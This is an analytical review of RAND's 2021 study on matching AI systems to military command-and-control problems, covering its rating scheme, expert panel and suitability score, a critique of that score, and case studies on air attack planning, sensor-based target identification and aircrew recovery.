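# RAND's 2021 study of machine learning for military command and control

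## Command problems and what makes them hard

Command and control (C2) is a commander's direction of assigned forces, including planning, coordinating and monitoring what they do. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system suits a particular C2 problem. They wrote for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, in the division that carries out studies for the US Air Force. They argued that the games at which AI systems have beaten people resemble C2 much less than one might think, and that the Air Force should examine the C2 problem before choosing an AI system.

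The Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate asked for the study in 2019. RAND published it on July 15, 2021, but the team had shared its findings with the Air Force on March 11, 2020 and issued a draft report a month later. The team rated no large language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Its ratings of command problems are probably less out of date than its ratings of AI systems, since planners in 2026 still face jamming, missing intelligence and deadlines.

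AI victories at games prompted the study. In the 2010s AI systems came to outplay elite human players at go, no-limit Texas hold'em poker and StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and attack one another. People had once thought that each of these games called for uniquely human abilities. The games also seem progressively closer to war, since go has an enormous number of possible positions, poker adds hidden cards, and StarCraft II adds continuous play among several players. The Department of Defense often cited military uses for the techniques behind these results, but Walsh and colleagues thought it still had no good way to tell which system would carry over to which military task. On RAND's page for the study, they explain that game-playing algorithms exploit regularity, which nature and the adversary break in military tasks.

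The study's title refers to machine learning (ML), but its method covers AI in general. AI is concerned with machines that behave rationally given what they know. ML is the part of AI in which a system learns a task from data or simulated practice instead of explicit instructions. A program that builds a flight schedule by solving equations someone wrote for it counts here as AI but not as ML. A shortage of data hurts a learning system far more than one that calculates from given rules, so a command problem can be poorly suited to ML but fairly well suited to other kinds of AI.

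### The air operations center and its 72-hour cycle

The Air Force runs an air campaign from an air operations center, a headquarters whose large staff plans, directs and assesses what the aircraft do. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) sets out five divisions for the center: strategy; combat plans; combat operations; intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; and air mobility. Much of their work goes into the air tasking order, which lists every aircraft's tasks for one 24-hour period.

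Writing an air tasking order takes about three days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the timeline in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counting hours back from the start of flying. From hour 72 to hour 60, commanders turn guidance from higher command into objectives. From hour 60 to hour 36, the staff develop and rank targets. From hour 48 to hour 18, planners choose a weapon for each target and find the aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers to deliver it. This produces the master air attack plan, a daily schedule that assigns aircraft and tankers to missions. From hour 18 to hour 12, they convert the plan into the tasking order, adding call signs, radio frequencies, times over target and refuelling points. Crews then fly the missions, and analysts assess the damage.

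The tasking cycles overlap. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a related RAND study, describes a staff that plans the next two days' orders while crews fly today's. The U.S. Air Force expects a center to have five orders in hand at any time, including those whose results analysts are still assessing. The 72-hour figure is nominal, and *The Tasking Cycle*, an older U.S. Air Force doctrine paper, puts the usual development time at 44 to 96 hours.

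This slowness is one reason the Air Force wants help from AI. Lingel and colleagues point out that a 72-hour cycle will not work well against an adversary who can reach his objectives in 60 hours. The cycle had problems in easier wars too. In the 1991 Gulf War, between 20 and 40 percent of sorties changed between conception and execution, and in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 percent of aim points belonged to targets that the staff had planned outside the cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that General Tommy Franks was frustrated during that invasion because he had to wait three or four days for strikes on known targets that had become urgent. The 72-hour timeline was still standard when they wrote in July 2026.

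### Ten ways for a problem to be hard

A fast machine cannot necessarily take over a slow process. To find out what stands in the way, Walsh and colleagues reviewed a literature that starts with Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 distinguished "tame" from "wicked" problems and listed ten characteristics of wicked ones. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and its solutions can be judged good or bad but not true or false. Every wicked problem is essentially unique, and the planner who faces it "has no right to be wrong". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook has a more technical list of characteristics, such as whether a system can observe everything relevant and whether the results of its actions are certain. A 2019 list of obstacles to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, overlaps heavily with both. The RAND team used this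 material, along with interviews with officers and AI experts, to make a list of ten problem characteristics in four groups.

Two of the characteristics that make command problems hard concern time. Operational tempo is the rate at which a staff must plan, replan and execute. For example, a staff may have only a few minutes to strike a target that has just appeared. The rate of environment change is how quickly past tactics and learning go out of date, as they do when commanders issue new rules of engagement.

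The team grouped problem complexity and reducibility under complexity. Problem complexity combines the number of possible situations with the number of actions open to the commander, so it grows with the number and types of sensors the commander has. Reducibility is how far people can split a problem into parts and solve them separately. A master air attack plan is only partly reducible, because the cells that plan different kinds of mission have to coordinate and so work side by side.

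Five characteristics describe the quality of information:

- Data availability covers the quantity, quality and representativeness of data for training and testing a system. Personnel recovery, the effort to find and bring back isolated people, has no simulator and only dozens of past cases to learn from.
- Environmental clutter and noise are signals from other processes that contaminate the ones of interest. Bad weather does this to a radar, and so does an enemy with decoys and jammers.
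- Stochasticity of action outcomes is the unpredictability of what an action immediately does. A missile has only some probability of destroying its target.
- Clarity of goals is how well anyone can put a value on an outcome. A staff may know that a strike hit a bridge and still be unsure how far that advanced the campaign.
- Incompleteness of information is what the commander does not know about the battlefield or about the adversary's intentions. Planners of Tomahawk cruise missile strikes lose contact with a submarine whenever it goes below periscope depth.

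The importance category contains one characteristic, operational risks and benefits, which covers what the commander stands to lose or gain. The extreme case is nuclear retargeting, in which planners try to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can launch them. In the study's second volume, Walsh and colleagues add that this characteristic involves value judgements. Lives and equipment have no common unit of value, and law or ethics can rule out an option whatever its expected value.

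Each characteristic gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). A higher rating means a harder problem, so a 3 for data availability means that data are scarce. The team described the steps of each scale. For tempo, 0 means responses on a timescale of weeks, 1 means days, 2 means hours, 3 means minutes and 4 means seconds or less. The ratings later go into the suitability score, which matches problems with AI systems. Here are the ratings for two games and three command processes. In sensor management, an air battle manager controls the sensors aboard a radar aircraft to detect, track and identify other objects in the air.

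| Characteristic (higher = harder) | Chess | StarCraft II | Master air attack planning | Sensor management | Nuclear retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rate of environment change | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Problem complexity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low reducibility | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low data availability | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
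| Stochasticity of action outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Low clarity of goals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Incompleteness of information | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Operational risks and benefits | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

### Ten games against ten command processes

Walsh and colleagues rated ten games and test environments in this way: tic-tac-toe, Tetris, checkers, chess, go, Texas hold'em, bridge, StarCraft II, and two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and teaching a two-legged figure to run. They compared these with ten command processes from the Army, Navy and Air Force: master air attack planning, sensor management, nuclear retargeting, personnel recovery, Tomahawk planning, reassigning reconnaissance aircraft and other intelligence assets, assessing air operations, the Army's preparation of battlefield intelligence, and the Army's separate planning procedures for higher and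 lower echelons.

The command processes had far more of the ten characteristics than the games did. The median was 9 for command processes and 2.5 for games, and 93 percent of the ratings for command processes were above zero, compared with 30 percent for games. Personnel recovery, the command process with the fewest characteristics, had eight, which is two more than bridge, the game with the most.

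Tempo is the only respect in which the games are harder than the command processes, averaging 3.4 against 2.2. Most games are over within an hour, while a staff plans for hours or days. The gap also partly reflects the choice of processes, because the team looked mainly at planning above the level of the single aircraft, and a pilot in a dogfight would rate a 4. Still, the result is slightly awkward for anyone who wants AI in the air operations center for its speed.

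Games and command problems get similar ratings for problem complexity, at 1.9 and 1.8. This is surprising at first, especially since chess and nuclear retargeting both get a 2. RAND explains that planners at this level can ignore most of the detail in the world. A Tomahawk flies through continuous space, for example, but its planner only sets waypoints. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the rating depend on how somebody has already simplified the problem. A system that had to do the simplifying itself would face a harder problem.

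In averages calculated here from the published ratings, command processes score 2.9 for scarce data and 2.8 for stakes, but only 1.1 for unclear goals. Games score 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the same three measures. All seven zeros among the command ratings are for unclear goals or unpredictable action outcomes. The problems the officers rated are better described as data-poor and dangerous than as open-ended, although readers often take the study to show that ML struggles with open-ended problems. An adversary contributes to clutter (2.2) and incomplete information (2.6), but neither rating separates the enemy's effects from those of weather or distance.

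Data is scarce for several reasons. A game is its own simulator, so a program can play as many rounds of chess as its computers allow. Bridge is the exception among the games, because a human partner is hard to simulate. Command has no such built-in simulator. The Army does not routinely record the output of its main planning process, and although a simulator of air operations exists, running it often enough to cover the possibilities can take too much computing. Models of physics are also more mature than models of how an adversary behaves. Six years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to AI support for the air tasking cycle is access to data, much of which sits in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units, and that writing the software is a lesser problem. They meant the data a system needs while it is running, whereas the RAND ratings concern data for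 training and testing, so fixing one problem would not automatically fix the other.

The study also compares allocating aircraft to targets with scheduling parcel deliveries, for which good algorithms exist. The military task's low rating for unclear goals fits that comparison, since the planners start from a ranked list of targets. But the ratings also suggest that the two problems differ, because a parcel company has years of delivery records and no opponent.

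Walsh and colleagues concluded that the command processes "exemplify wicked problems". By Rittel and Webber's criteria, this is about half right. High stakes match the criterion that the planner has no right to be wrong, and scarce data fit the idea that every problem is essentially unique. But the criteria that make wickedness philosophically interesting, that a problem has no definitive formulation and its solutions are never simply true or false, concern goals, and the ratings for unclear goals are low. This may be partly because most of the processes begin after a superior has set the objectives. An officer who receives a ranked target list will find the goal fairly clear. The Army's preparation of battlefield intelligence, which is closer to working out what is going on, got a 3. Walsh and colleagues also argue for wickedness on the grounds that difficulties may amplify each other, which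 a count of characteristics cannot capture. To them, a problem that is both complex and dangerous seems harder than a complex problem and a dangerous one taken separately.

Walsh and colleagues explain in the second volume that games and command processes were rated differently. Two members of the research team rated each game, and their ratings always matched or were one step apart. They then settled any differences by discussion. Each command process was rated by one officer with at least two years' experience of the function, in an interview with a researcher. With only one rater per process, agreement between raters could not be measured, and Walsh and colleagues call for more research on this. The gap between the ratings for games and command also partly reflects who gave them, since the researchers were rating pastimes and test programs while the officers were rating their own profession.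 Officers may well think their work is harder than an outsider would. That could move a rating by a step, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in, say, data or stakes.

Some ratings also depend on where the rater thought the problem ended. Master air attack planning is rated 0 for the unpredictability of action outcomes, although weapons miss and aircraft break down. That rating makes sense if the job ends when the plan is written, but much less if the plan has to hold up during the day's operations. The report also contains a small error. Its text gives the number of characteristics present in chess as four, but the table has three, and the published 30 percent is based on three.

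Walsh and colleagues counted a characteristic as present to at least a moderate extent if its rating was above zero, which is generous to a 1 on a scale that runs to 4. With a cutoff of 2 instead (again calculated here), the figures are 28 percent for games and 70 percent for command, so the gap narrows but remains large. With a cutoff of 3, they are 18 and 38 percent, and ten of the games' eighteen high ratings are for tempo. However, the two sets overlap at a cutoff of 2, where Tomahawk planning has four characteristics, the same number as StarCraft II and Texas hold'em and two fewer than bridge. Command is harder than games on the whole, but a particular command process may not be, which is a reason to rate each process separately.

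## How the study matches AI systems to command problems

As well as rating the command problem, the analyst rates an AI system on eight solution capabilities, and then works out how well they suit the problem. Walsh and colleagues compare this to fitting a key to a lock. The capabilities use the same scale of 0 to 4 as the problem characteristics, but here a high rating is good.

- Computational efficiency is how slowly a system's need for time and memory grows as the problem gets bigger. A program that plans tanker flights gets a 2 if twice as many tankers take it twice as long. It gets a 0 if two tankers take 8 seconds and eight take 2,000.
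- Data efficiency is how little training data the system needs before its answers are acceptable.
- Soundness means giving only valid answers. A sound planner never schedules a mission that the aircraft lack the fuel to fly.
- Optimality is how close the answers come to the best possible one. A sound plan can still be a poor plan.
- Robustness is giving reasonable outputs, or failing gracefully, in unanticipated circumstances. A system can be sound without being robust, if it is always right on well-formed input but gives a plausible wrong answer when the input is garbled.
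- Learning is the ability to improve through training or experience.
- Explainability is how far a human expert can understand why the system produced a particular output.
- Assuredness is how far a human expert can establish that the system works as intended.

### Ratings of ten AI systems

The team rated ten systems, four of which learn. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network by trial and reward to estimate the value of each available action. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through future moves. Instance-based learning retrieves similar past experiences from memory. A recurrent neural network feeds its earlier outputs back in as inputs.

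The other six follow procedures that people wrote. Iterated-width planning explores only options that contain something it has not yet encountered. Alpha-beta pruning, the classic method of chess programs, looks ahead through moves and replies and drops any line that a sensible opponent could exploit. The exact optimiser, a mixed-integer program, searches for the best schedule that satisfies a set of equations. The greedy heuristic schedules missions in order of priority until the aircraft run out. An influence network calculates the probabilities of outcomes from judgements about cause and effect. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines the best solutions in a population of candidates.

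| System | Computational efficiency | Data efficiency | Soundness | Optimality | Robustness | Learning | Explainability | Assuredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaZero | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Instance-based learning | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recurrent neural network | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Iterated-width planning | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
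| Alpha-beta pruning | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Exact optimiser | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Greedy heuristic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Influence network | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The systems that learn averaged 0 for assuredness and 0.8 for data efficiency, against 3.3 and 3.7 for those that do not. They also did worse on soundness (1.8 against 3.8) and explainability (0.5 against 2.8). The first volume prints their explainability as -0.8, which is impossible on this scale, but its table gives 0.5. Learning systems did better on computational efficiency (3.3 against 1.8). Walsh and colleagues call the two groups' robustness averages of 0.8 and 2 "similar", which is strange because robustness counts for more than anything else in the final score.

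No system in the sample combines learning with assuredness. The learning systems all score 0 for assuredness, and the rest score 0 for learning. This is the most important result in the table because a commander facing a changing enemy would want both.

The ratings come from source code, published descriptions and an interview with a RAND researcher who knew the system, and some are open to question. Systems that do not train score high on data efficiency almost automatically, because they need no training data. But alpha-beta pruning depends on rules of thumb from human experts, and iterated-width planning needs an accurate simulator. None of the eight capabilities measures how much of this knowledge people must supply, which matters in command because good models of the adversary are scarce.

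AlphaZero's score of 0 for robustness is also doubtful. In the second volume, Walsh and colleagues justify it by saying that AlphaZero does not carry over what it learns in one game to another. That limits its generality, but it is hard to see how it affects whether AlphaZero copes with surprises within a game. Deep Q-learning's score of 4 for computational efficiency applies only to quick reactions, and Walsh and colleagues give it a 1 for planning.

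### The expert panel

To match AI systems to command problems, the team needed to know which system capabilities matter for which problem characteristics. It found no such mapping in the literature, so it asked a panel of AI researchers. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own.

Ten characteristics and eight capabilities make 80 pairs. In the first round, the experts rated how important the capability in each pair was, from 1 to 9, and explained their ratings. In the second, they looked at charts of the group's answers and discussed them online, and in the third they could change their ratings. The team called a pair critical if its median rating fell in the top third of the scale, which gave 36 critical pairs.

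Robustness was critical for nine of the ten characteristics and assuredness for seven. Optimality was critical for only one characteristic, operational risks and benefits. Six capabilities were critical for problem complexity, the most for any characteristic, and only one was critical for reducibility, the fewest.

The experts' written comments help to explain these ratings. Several experts wanted assuredness at high tempo because nobody would have time to check the outputs. In 22 comments, experts dismissed optimality for complex problems because it is probably unobtainable in the real world. This seems to confuse feasibility with value, since a better answer is still worth having even though a perfect one may be out of reach. The score nevertheless later treats optimality as irrelevant to complex problems. Some experts likewise marked explainability down at high tempo because it might not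 be feasible, although they thought it useful.

Attendance fell from 49 in the first round to 38 in the second and 25 in the third. The first volume says the team invited 50 people, while the second says 60. Sixty is probably right, because 49 participants out of 60 matches the published response rate of 82 percent. Also, the first volume's breakdown of its 50 invitees by employer adds up to 49, the number who took part.

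The team reported that disagreement fell from eight pairs to three, and took this as a sign of growing consensus. Some of the fall may have come from people leaving. The test for disagreement was also lenient. It compares the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings with this threshold:

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the median from 5)

Experts count as disagreeing about a pair if the gap is larger than the threshold. For a pair with a median of 7, the threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.35. If the 30th percentile were 4 and the 70th were 8, the gap would be only 4, so the pair would pass as agreed and critical even though nearly a third of the experts had rated it no higher than moderately important. The test therefore allows the widest spread of ratings for pairs with the most extreme medians, including the critical ones.

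Walsh and colleagues concede that they did not choose the experts at random and that most worked in military settings, so the results apply best to military AI.

### Scoring two chess programs

The suitability score combines the two sets of ratings:

S = sum of p × c over the 36 critical pairs

Here p is the problem's rating for a characteristic and c is the system's rating for a capability. Pairs that the panel did not judge critical contribute nothing.

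Chess, the study's first worked example, scores 3 for tempo, 2 for complexity, 3 for low reducibility and 0 for everything else. The critical capabilities for tempo are computational efficiency, soundness, robustness and assuredness. Alpha-beta pruning is rated 3, 4, 2 and 4 on these, so tempo contributes 3 × 13 = 39 points. Complexity has six critical capabilities, on which alpha-beta pruning's ratings add up to 17, so it contributes 2 × 17 = 34. The only critical capability for low reducibility is assuredness, which adds 3 × 4 = 12 and brings the total to 85.

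AlphaZero gets 21 points for tempo, 12 for complexity and none for low reducibility, for a total of 33. Yet it is the better player. In 2018 it beat Stockfish, until then the most powerful chess program.

Walsh and colleagues noticed the problem and tried two changes. They first raised the stakes of chess from 0 to 4, reasoning that researchers in computer chess care about winning above all. This made optimality count, but it also added points for explainability and assuredness, and alpha-beta pruning's lead over AlphaZero widened to 149 against 61. They then also changed the optimality ratings to 1 for alpha-beta pruning and 4 for AlphaZero, which still left the scores at 145 against 65. They argue that AlphaZero showed its superiority in the "rarefied context of game play", whereas they designed the method for AI in the real world.

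An air force cannot carry out a plan just because the program that produced it wins games, and it has good reason to prefer a weaker system that it can check. The panel also had military uses in mind, so its judgements may not apply to chess.

If the score measures how trustworthy a system is, the chess result is understandable, but then a high score is no evidence that the system does the job well. In the original calculation, playing strength contributes nothing, because the study treats optimality as critical only when the stakes are high, and nothing is at stake in chess. For the same reason, assuredness hardly matters in chess, yet it supplies 32 of alpha-beta pruning's 85 points. Chess is also the only worked example where a clear public record already showed which system performs better, and the score ranks the two in the wrong order.

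### Scoring planners for the master air attack plan

The military example compares the greedy heuristic with the exact optimiser for the master air attack plan. To simplify the arithmetic, this report gives each capability a weight, which is the sum of the problem ratings of all the characteristics for which it is critical. Robustness, for example, is critical for every characteristic except low reducibility, and the ratings of those nine add up to 16. Multiplying the weight by the system's rating for that capability gives the points below. The totals for the heuristic and the optimiser come from the study, and AlphaZero's is calculated here in the same way.

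| Capability | Sum of problem ratings | Greedy heuristic | Exact optimiser | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | 6 | 24 | 0 | 18 |
| Data efficiency | 9 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Soundness | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Optimality | 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Robustness | 16 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Learning | 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Explainability | 8 | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| Assuredness | 13 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Total (maximum 284) | 71 | 199 | 176 | 80 |

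The heuristic scores 23 points higher than the optimiser, gaining 24 on computational efficiency and 8 on explainability but losing 9 on optimality. These scores sensibly reflect the choice between a quick planner and a thorough one. When the team ran both programs, the heuristic was much faster and the optimiser produced better plans. Speed counts for more than quality in the scoring because the panel found computational efficiency critical for three characteristics and optimality for one, but whether it should is a separate question.

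The size of the heuristic's lead over the optimiser is also doubtful. On the study's scale, a 0 for computational efficiency means that running time grows exponentially, and a 4 means that it stays constant. Walsh and colleagues justify the optimiser's 0 by saying that its running time grows polynomially, but that would be a 1. They justify the heuristic's 4 by saying that its running time grows linearly or less, but linear growth would be a 2. If the ratings followed these reasons literally, the heuristic would score 187 and the optimiser 182.

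AlphaZero scores 80 out of 284, which fits the study's general argument that systems built for games do not suit command. It trails the heuristic by 119 points overall, and its largest deficits are 52 points on assuredness, 36 on data efficiency, and 32 each on robustness and explainability. The lack of data therefore counts heavily against AlphaZero, but the difficulty of checking it counts more. The other learning systems score between 71 and 119. Five of the six systems that do not learn score between 173 and 199, and the sixth, the genetic algorithm, scores 89.

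### Weaknesses of the score

Alpha-beta pruning would score 196 for master air attack planning by these sums, 20 points more than the exact optimiser. That result is hard to defend, because alpha-beta pruning chooses moves in games where two opponents take turns and has no obvious way to assign tankers to aircraft. Walsh and colleagues themselves write that algorithms like alpha-beta pruning and AlphaZero "are not easily adapted to most C2 tasks". The scores don't reflect this because none of the eight capabilities covers whether a system can do the task at all. An analyst has to decide that beforehand, and the study does say that some candidates will drop out early as obviously poor fits.

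The problem ratings, the system ratings and the choice of critical pairs are all expert judgements, and the team did not test whether higher scores go with better measured performance over a range of tasks. The team acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative and suggests that quantitative measures could replace them.

The second serious fault is that points from one capability can make up for a total lack of another. A planner with a 4 for everything except soundness, and a 0 for that, would score 264 for the master air attack plan. This is far ahead of the heuristic, even though the planner's plans might be impossible to fly. A planner with a 0 only for assuredness would score 232. The comparison with a lock and key fails here, because a key with one wrong notch does not open the door. Minimum ratings for the essential capabilities would prevent this. The study comes close to this idea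 when it says that a comparison should end in misalignment, partial alignment (the system would fit if a named gap were closed) or perfect alignment, but it gives no rule for turning a score into one of these verdicts.

Every critical pair has the same weight. A pair with a median rating of 9 counts no more than one with a median of 7, and a pair with a median of 6 does not count at all. Walsh and colleagues concede this and suggest using continuous weights instead. Capabilities can still differ in weight. In the air attack example, robustness has more than five times the weight of optimality, mostly because it appears in nine pairs and optimality in one. Some of this is double counting. The panel's ratings for clutter and for unpredictable outcomes were closely correlated (r² = 0.89), so a problem with both adds points twice for much the same need.

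Scores also rise with the difficulty of the problem, so they are comparable only between systems on the same problem. AlphaZero's score is 33 for chess and 80 for the master air attack plan, but this doesn't mean it is better suited to planning air attacks. When the team raised the stakes of chess, the score for the same alpha-beta pruning program rose from 85 to 149. Dividing each score by the maximum possible for that problem would mostly make scores comparable across problems. The maximum is 108 for chess and 284 for the air attack plan, so AlphaZero's scores come to 31 and 28 percent.

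Even on a single problem, small differences in score mean little. Walsh and colleagues also scored a hybrid system, in which the optimiser starts from the heuristic's schedule and improves it. The hybrid scored 200, one point more than the heuristic, and they concluded that it was more suitable than either part alone. But changing a single robustness rating by one step would move a score by 16 points. The hybrid may well be the best choice because it gives a quick answer and then a better one, but that advantage is clear without the score.

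Finally, the method assumes that a problem's characteristics stay fixed. The authors concede that they may vary, for example between a commander who has the initiative and one who is trying to seize it. If a planning staff had to replan within minutes, the tempo rating would rise from 2 to 3, which would change the weights of four capabilities. An analyst can allow for this by rating the same process under several conditions. If the same system ranks first each time, its ranking at least doesn't depend on a single scenario.

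## Three case studies and the advice to the Air Force

Suitability scores are based on opinions, so Walsh and colleagues also built and ran systems for three command problems. They compared two programs for writing a master air attack plan, trained a learning system to identify targets, and calculated plans for rescuing a missing aircrew. Only the target-identification system uses ML.

### Planning a day of air attacks

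When the team did its research, two shifts of planners worked for 24 hours on each master air attack plan, mostly by hand. In the test, a program received 50 partly planned missions, each with a value, a duration and a list of the aircraft it needed. It had 20 aircraft of five types, spread over eight bases, and four tankers. It had to decide which missions to fly and when, which aircraft to send, and where they would refuel. An aircraft could fly again only after it had returned to base for maintenance, fuel and weapons. The quality of a plan was the total value of its missions.

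The team simplified the problem a good deal by assuming that all aircraft were available all day, any tanker could refuel any aircraft, and refuelling took no time. Nothing in the model happened by chance, so no aircraft broke down or was shot down.

The team first drew 100 small problems of ten missions each from the full list. The exact optimiser found the best plan every time. The greedy heuristic, which schedules missions in order of priority, found it in 46 percent of cases but was orders of magnitude faster. On the full problem, the heuristic came within 17 percent of the optimum in two seconds. The optimiser took ten minutes to overtake it and came within 2 percent after ten hours. The optimiser had still not finished by then, so the "optimum" is presumably an upper limit that the software calculated. If the best achievable plan is worth less than that limit, both programs came slightly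 closer to it than these figures suggest.

Both programs scheduled just over 30 missions, but the optimiser chose and timed them better. The heuristic ignores the resources a mission uses, so it can tie up many aircraft on one that is only slightly more valuable than an alternative needing fewer. The optimiser also timed missions in the same area so that they could share a tanker. Each of its tanker flights served 7.5 missions on average, compared with 2.6 for the heuristic, which would matter a lot to an air force short of tankers.

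The optimiser can also take on new requirements. When communications are poor, for example, it helps if the aircraft on a mission come from the same base. The team added a penalty for mixing bases, and the average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4 with no loss of value. The team also proposed a way to trade value against risk. The optimiser would find the best plan under a cap on total risk, then repeat the search with slightly higher caps to give the commander a range of plans to choose from.

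The heuristic has the better suitability score, but the experiment is more useful because it shows that the choice depends on how long the staff can wait. The heuristic is better for the first ten minutes, and the optimiser after that. The switch would probably come later with more missions and sooner with a faster computer.

The hybrid, which gives the optimiser the heuristic's plan as a starting point, could avoid the need to choose between the two. Its suitability score is 200, one point above the heuristic's, but Walsh and colleagues give no running times or plan values for it, so it is unclear how much time the starting plan would save.

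### Identifying targets with a noisy sensor

For the second case study, the team modified StarCraft II so that a learning system controlled a single aircraft and had to identify two ground units as friend or foe. The units moved in fixed, overlapping circles on a map without obstacles. The game normally labels each unit's owner, but the team hid the labels so that the system had to rely on a simulated sensor.

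In the noisy version of the task, the sensor became less accurate with distance. It was almost always right at very short range, but only half the time at five pixels or more on a screen 32 pixels wide. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, so the system had to learn to stay close to its targets.

The learner was an Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning system with two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. Twenty copies trained in parallel and pooled what they learned. The system began to earn rewards after identifying the same unit correctly five times in a row. After ten in a row, it could earn slightly more by moving on to the other unit.

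In half of the training conditions, the learner also had an adviser, a program that recommended where to put the aircraft. The adviser did not learn. The team gave it a table of the sensor's error rates at different distances, and it used them to predict what the sensor would report after each possible move. It then recommended the move that would most reduce uncertainty about the target, measured as entropy:

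H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible identity. If friend and foe are equally likely, H is 0.69. A reading from a position where the sensor is 50 percent accurate leaves H at 0.69, while one from a position where it is 90 percent accurate lowers H to 0.33. The adviser would therefore recommend the second position, but the learner could choose another move.

Performance was the number of consecutive correct identifications, up to ten for each unit, so the maximum was 20. Without noise, the learner came close to 20 after about 50 hours of training, with or without the adviser. With noise, the unadvised learner still scored below 10 after 200 hours, which means it had not learned to observe both units. The advised learner passed 10, though it learned more slowly than it had without noise.

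This is the study's only direct evidence of ML breaking down, and it is very narrow. The team tested one learning algorithm, with one set of training parameters, on one pattern of noise. It published one training curve for each condition and did not discuss how much the results would vary across training runs. The targets never hid, jammed the sensor or changed their routes.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that only the advised system was "robust against sensor noise". But they define robustness as coping with unanticipated circumstances, and here the noise was present throughout training. The unadvised system failed to learn the skill in the first place. That is a problem for developers, but testing would reveal it before the system reached a command post. People usually worry more about a system that learns its task well and then fails when the enemy does something new. That failure is more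 dangerous, and the team did not test for it.

The rewards may have contributed to the failure. If the sensor's errors were independent, a learner at long range had only a 1 in 32 chance of making five correct identifications in a row. Noise therefore made the readings unreliable and the rewards rare. A small reward for moving closer might have helped the learner without an adviser.

The adviser benefited from having the sensor's error rates in advance, but an enemy who jams the sensor could make those rates wrong. The team also never tested the adviser alone, and it might have done just as well without the learner. In that case, the experiment supports using a model of the sensor but gives little reason to combine that model with ML.

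### Rescuing an aircrew

The third case study, on personnel recovery, uses a human expert's knowledge because there are too few past cases for a system to learn from. In the scenario, a Blue aircrew has failed to check in after an intelligence flight over Red territory. A satellite has detected a brief burst of heat, and a locator beacon is sending an intermittent signal from the same place. Red's leaders have privately indicated that they will not interfere with rescue flights. Blue's commander wants the crew back above all, but also wants the sensitive equipment on board secured or destroyed.

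Walsh and colleagues turned this into a two-round game. Three facts describe the situation at the start of each round: whether Blue has air superiority, whether Red is cooperative, and whether the crew is broadcasting its position. In the first round, Blue can send surveillance drones, mobilise recovery teams and establish regular contact with the crew, in any combination its resources allow. In the second, Blue can resupply the crew, neutralise threats to them and secure the equipment. Red's actions include creating a no-fly zone and degrading GPS signals near the site.

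The expert estimates how strongly each fact affects each action's chance of success, and how strongly each action affects the facts that follow. A low influence is 0.3, a medium one 0.6 and a high one 0.9, with a minus sign if it makes the result less likely. For instance, Blue's air superiority has an influence of −0.9 on Red's attempt to station fighter patrols near the site, so Red is highly unlikely to succeed. Each link also needs a second number for the effect when the fact is false or nobody takes the action. By this report's count, the example uses 134 numbers, many of them zero. Walsh and colleagues attribute the numbers to an interview with a personnel recovery expert in one place and to a simplified formula in another, so it is unclear how much they reflect expert judgment.

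An influence network combines these numbers. It uses Bayes's theorem to update the probability of each action's success and then of each fact, working forward through both rounds. At the end it gives the chances that Blue secures the crew and the equipment, from which the program calculates the value of the result to Blue:

value = 0.8 × crew secured + 0.2 × equipment secured

Each side has six yes-or-no choices over the two rounds, so each has 2⁶ = 64 possible strategies. Limited resources reduce these to 30 for Blue and 27 for Red. The program evaluates all 810 pairings and searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

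In the equilibrium for this case, each side chooses at random between two plans. With a probability of 66.8 percent, Blue sends drones, contacts the crew and then secures the equipment. Otherwise, it mobilises recovery teams and then neutralises threats to the crew. With a probability of 66.3 percent, Red creates a no-fly zone. Otherwise, it negotiates the crew's return and alerts its citizens. Under either plan, Red then degrades satellite signals near the crew.

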